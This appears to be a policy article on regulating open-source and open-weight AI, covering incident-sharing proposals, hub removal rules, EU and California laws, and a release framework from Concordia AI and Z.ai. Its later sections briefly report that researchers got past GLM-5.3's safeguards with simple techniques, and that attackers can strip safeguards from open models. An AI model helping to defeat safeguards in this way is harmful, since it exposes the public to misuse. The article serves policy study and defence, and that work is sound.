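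Nvidia's alliance avoids the problem of early access because it develops tools in the open. Its approach is also less direct, since a better tool for isolating AI agents could prevent many future incidents but won't patch a newly reported flaw.

### Sharing what went wrong

Coordinated disclosure works reasonably well for a flaw in a particular piece of software. It is less suited to incidents in which an AI agent did something dangerous because of how its model, tools and permissions interacted. Companies usually investigate such incidents internally, so others don't learn from them.

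The Open Secure AI Alliance has proposed a channel for these cases, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). As Red Hat describes it, a neutral body would confidentially collect and analyse reports of AI failures, then distribute the lessons without blaming anyone. Red Hat, Nvidia, the Linux Foundation and others drafted the proposal and posted it on GitHub, where anyone can comment or suggest changes.

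Something like SAFE might have saved a little time in July 2026, when Hugging Face and OpenAI took four days after the first public report to realise they were investigating the same intrusion. It couldn't have shortened the three days OpenAI needed to trace the activity to its own tests.

Confidentiality encourages companies to report incidents, but it also keeps details from small developers outside the group. A voluntary channel will also tend to miss the most embarrassing incidents, especially if companies fear that a report could end up in court. Authorities could help by promising not to punish companies for honest mistakes they report promptly. They could also contribute anonymised lessons to the channel from the incident reports that state laws already require.

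Any channel needs enough staff to read what comes in. Saini reports that GitHub made more than 6,000 decisions a month about security advisories between March and May 2026 and still received more reports than it could review.

Public drafting still favours large companies. Anyone may comment on SAFE, but Nvidia and Red Hat can pay people to spend weeks on it, while volunteers have to do it in the evening. Governments could pay a few independent maintainers to take part. The imbalance matters more once a law relies on a standard, as California's new labelling law does, because whoever shapes the standard also shapes what the law requires. The Californian law requires hidden labels in AI-generated images, video and audio to work with widely adopted specifications. According to *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now*, a software developer's blog post about the bill, only one existing standard,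 C2PA Content Credentials, realistically qualifies.

### Checks and removal rules at hubs

Hubs can act much faster than governments. CISA worked with open-source communities on security principles for package registries, and five major registries, including PyPI, have taken steps in line with them. CISA wants sites that distribute AI models, code and training data to work towards the same principles and consider what else AI requires. This approach takes little government effort because the hubs do the work, but a hub can ignore the principles.

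Tse and colleagues would give hubs a larger role. They argue that once a developer has published a model's weights, hubs and hosting firms are the main places left to check users' identities and monitor use. Hosting firms can realistically do both. A hub can check who downloads a model, but it can't see what they do with it afterwards, and one approved user can pass a copy to anyone. Tse and colleagues also acknowledge that people who upload derivatives don't reliably carry over the original model's restrictions on use.

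California will test a stricter approach from 1 January 2027, when it will bar model-download sites from knowingly hosting any generative AI system that fails to add the required hidden labels. *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now* gives the penalty as $5,000 per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. The post predicts that hubs will respond by using crude filters, blocking users in certain places or requiring uploaders to vouch for their models. The word "knowingly" could also discourage hubs from checking models closely.

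Hugging Face gains roughly 2,500 models each day. If an automatic filter wrongly blocked 1% of them, 25 developers a day would need a way to appeal. A better rule would protect a hub that followed a published procedure: scan every upload, investigate complaints by a deadline, tell the uploader why a model came down, and hear appeals. The procedure should also cover close copies of a removed model, since otherwise the uploader could rename it and upload it again.

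### How did open-source groups influence the EU AI Act?

Authorities can avoid some bad rules by consulting developers before a law is final. Open-source groups campaigned for changes to the EU AI Act while EU institutions were still negotiating it. EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, a joint paper by six organisations that included GitHub, Hugging Face and Creative Commons, made five requests:

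1. Define the components of AI systems clearly.
2. Confirm that people who develop open components together and post them publicly don't take on the Act's duties by doing so.
3. Have the EU's AI Office work with the open-source community.
4. Let researchers do limited testing in real-world conditions.
5. Match the duties for large general models to the different ways people develop and use them.

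The final Act partly met the second and fifth requests through its exemptions for open-source tools and models. The campaign wasn't solely responsible, since the European Parliament's draft already contained some protection for open source and many others were lobbying too.

The groups also had plenty of time. In *California's AI reforms scare all developers, not just big tech*, Brooks contrasts the EU's three years and thousands of amendments with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on large AI models that was on course to pass in under six months. Brooks was head of public policy at Stability AI, which publishes open image models, so the company had a stake in the outcome.

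SB 1047 also shows how accommodating open models can weaken a law. The bill required developers to be able to shut down their models, but lawmakers narrowed this duty to exclude copies that others had obtained under a standard open licence. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, thezvi had thought this was the intention all along, but objected that it left nobody able to shut down an open model, the danger the duty was meant to address. The governor vetoed the bill, so the compromise never took effect.

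### What changed in California's age-signal law

California passed its Digital Age Assurance Act in 2025. Slater explains that it requires operating system providers to ask for a user's age or birth date when the user sets up an account, then make the user's age range available to apps. Apple and Microsoft can do this fairly easily because they control their systems and run their users' accounts, but many versions of Linux come from volunteers or small nonprofits and have no central accounts. The law also seemed to make people responsible for age signals even if they had only contributed code to an operating system or app.

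Open-source organisations, developers and users warned that small projects might have to stop serving people in California. Lawmakers responded with AB 1856, which clarifies that the duties apply to complete consumer products rather than their components. It also exempts anyone who distributes an operating system or app under a licence that lets people copy, redistribute and modify it. Colorado took a similar approach. The California Assembly accepted the final amendments by 69 votes to 0 on 27 August 2026, according to LegiScan's *California Assembly Bill 1856* (2026).

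Slater considers this a success because the age rules still apply to companies that can follow them. Slater thinks that open source shouldn't be exempt from regulation, but that a developer's duties should reflect what it knows and controls.

However, the exemption may have gone too far. Novaknown's *California’s ‘Linux Exemption’ May Be Much Bigger Than Linux* (2026) points out that it covers the *entity* that distributes qualifying software. Microsoft and Google both publish open-source programs, so either could argue that the whole company is exempt, including for Windows or Android. No court had ruled on this by the end of August, and a judge might well reject the argument. Lawmakers could have prevented this ambiguity by exempting the software instead of its distributor.

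### When a licence can't be taken back

A second California dispute, over the labelling law, concerned a developer's duties after it shares a model. Under the original 2024 law, a developer that licensed its image, video or audio generator had to require licensees to keep the hidden labels working. If it learned that a licensee had disabled them, it had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, according to the text in Orrick's *California AI Transparency Act and Amendment*. An early draft of SB 1000, the 2026 bill that amended the law, would have cut this to 48 hours, according to the California Legislature's *SB 1000 (Becker)*.

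GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs together asked for changes. They objected that open-source licences are permanent, which lets people safely build on the code. They proposed requiring developers only to explain good practice in their documentation, as in the EU's code on labelling AI content.

Other open-source advocates thought the companies were exaggerating. In *California AI Transparency Act amendment under consideration in SB 1000*, a template letter for supporters to send to lawmakers, Software Freedom Conservancy accuses the companies of "purposely misunderstanding" open-source licences. It says that none of them releases a complete generative AI system under such a licence, and that the GPL, a widely used open-source licence, already has clauses dealing with conflicting legal duties. The Conservancy found no fatal flaw in the bill.

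The June version greatly reduced the conflict. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026) explains that a developer would have to act only against an "identifiable" licensee, would have 72 hours to do so, and wouldn't have to monitor anyone. A volunteer who posted a model under the MIT licence would rarely know who had downloaded it and so would rarely have to act. The companies' objection still had some force where a developer knew who had disabled the labels, because the developer would then have had to end a licence whose terms made it permanent.

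The final law, in force since 30 September 2026, removes this conflict. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the developer can now notify the licensee instead of ending the licence. The licensee then has 96 hours to restore the labels or stop using the system, and must tell the developer which it did. If it does neither or doesn't reply, the developer reports it to the state's attorney general.

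The companies got compulsory revocation removed, but volunteers ended up with more duties than before. The original law covered only systems with more than a million monthly users, while the final law covers any generative system that is publicly accessible in California. A hobbyist who publishes a modified image generator may therefore have to provide hidden labels and a way to check them, even though California's separate law on frontier models does not cover hobbyists. The law lets them link to someone else's checking tool, which makes compliance much easier.

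It is also unclear how an open model could comply. The labels must be permanent or extremely hard to remove "to the extent technically feasible", but anyone who has the weights can switch the labelling off. The law could be read as requiring almost nothing of open models on this point, or as making some of them illegal to publish. Lawmakers should have settled this before the bill passed.

### Why the expertise is scarce

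Slater describes a "capacity gap" in open-source communities. To comment usefully on a bill, someone has to understand both how open projects work and how a court might read the text. Few people understand both, and they can earn far more at a law firm or a large company than at a volunteer project.

They also have to work quickly. The Assembly committee heard SB 1000 on 16 June, a week after its latest amendments. Even in August, *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now* found that a clause for enforcing the law against licensees referred to a paragraph that the bill had moved. Such mistakes are easy to fix if someone reads the whole text in time.

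Companies with policy teams will therefore often speak for "the community". On SB 1000, they concentrated on licences, which matter to their businesses, while the wider definition that covered hobbyists stayed in the bill. Governments could reduce this bias by paying independent nonprofits to review bills, giving people at least a month to read important changes, and asking a few maintainers what they would have to do on the day the law took effect. Such a review would cost little and could reach everyone the law covers, but it would fail if lawmakers asked for comments after making up their minds.

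### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai

Developers can also set rules for their own releases. In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai published a framework by Tse and colleagues that adapts an earlier frontier AI framework to open-weight models. It applies only to open models whose dangerous abilities approach or match those of the best existing models, so it doesn't cover most of what people post on hubs.

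The earlier framework often relies on a developer's ability to monitor or withdraw a model. Tse and colleagues go through its six stages and replace the steps that depend on this control.

| Stage | What changes when the developer loses control |
|---|---|
| Risk identification | Include misuse that the developer can't see, and flaws that spread to derivatives |
| Risk thresholds | Set stricter limits, because later controls can't make up for a dangerous ability |
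| Risk analysis | Test what a skilled attacker could turn the model into, as well as the released version |
| Risk evaluation | Give little credit to safeguards that people can remove |
| Risk mitigation | Do more before release, such as filtering training data, and ask hubs and hosts to do more afterwards |
| Risk governance | Share responsibility with the people who modify, host and use the model |

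To set the thresholds, a developer considers four dimensions together:

- **Deployment environment:** where people will run the model, and under what oversight.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm, from an ordinary user with a published jailbreak to a group with the developer's own resources.
- **Enabling capability:** what the model could help someone do after further training.
- **Societal resilience:** how well society can prevent the harm or recover from it.

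A model crosses the threshold when the first three create more risk than society can absorb. A model that is too dangerous in March could therefore be acceptable in September if people have installed the relevant patches. The four kinds of attacker also can't be judged separately, because a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the modified model for everyone else.

The developer then places the model in a green, yellow or red zone. The developer can publish a green model in full, but should restrict or phase the release of a yellow one, perhaps starting with vetted researchers, and should not release a red one before reassessing it. Developers should also repeat the relevant tests after any important change to the training data, the model's design or the release plan.

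This is a sensible way to think about a release, but it would be hard to enforce. Tse and colleagues recommend "holistic judgment" rather than a formula for combining the four dimensions. Two developers could choose different zones from the same evidence, and an outsider would struggle to prove that either had broken the rules. A gradual release in the yellow zone gives defenders time, but if the model stays the same, its weights will be just as dangerous when the developer publishes them.

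### Has the framework changed any releases?

No public evidence yet shows that the framework has delayed or changed a release, but it was only weeks old in early December. Tse and colleagues give GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. That model may have influenced the framework, but the framework can't have caused its delay, because Z.ai delayed it in August, three months before the framework came out. According to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum* (2026), Z.ai held back the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company expected. It published them on 28 August, after missing the date it had announced.

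GLM-5.3 also shows that a delay can achieve little. Even after the extra testing, Fasano and colleagues got past the model's safeguards most of the time with simple techniques. The Chinese technology news site ITHome reports in *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) that the model's licence requires a security review only for organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model as a service. These hosts probably already have the best security. Small hosting firms and people who run the model privately need no review.

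Z.ai has a reason to follow its own framework, since a serious attack with one of its models could bring tougher regulation, but it also has a reason to hurry when a rival is about to publish something similar. Governments can make it easier to be careful by offering quick, free testing before release, as UK AISI and CAISI did for some of Kimi K3's abilities. In return, they could ask Z.ai to say, before it posts the weights, which zone it has put its next model in and why.
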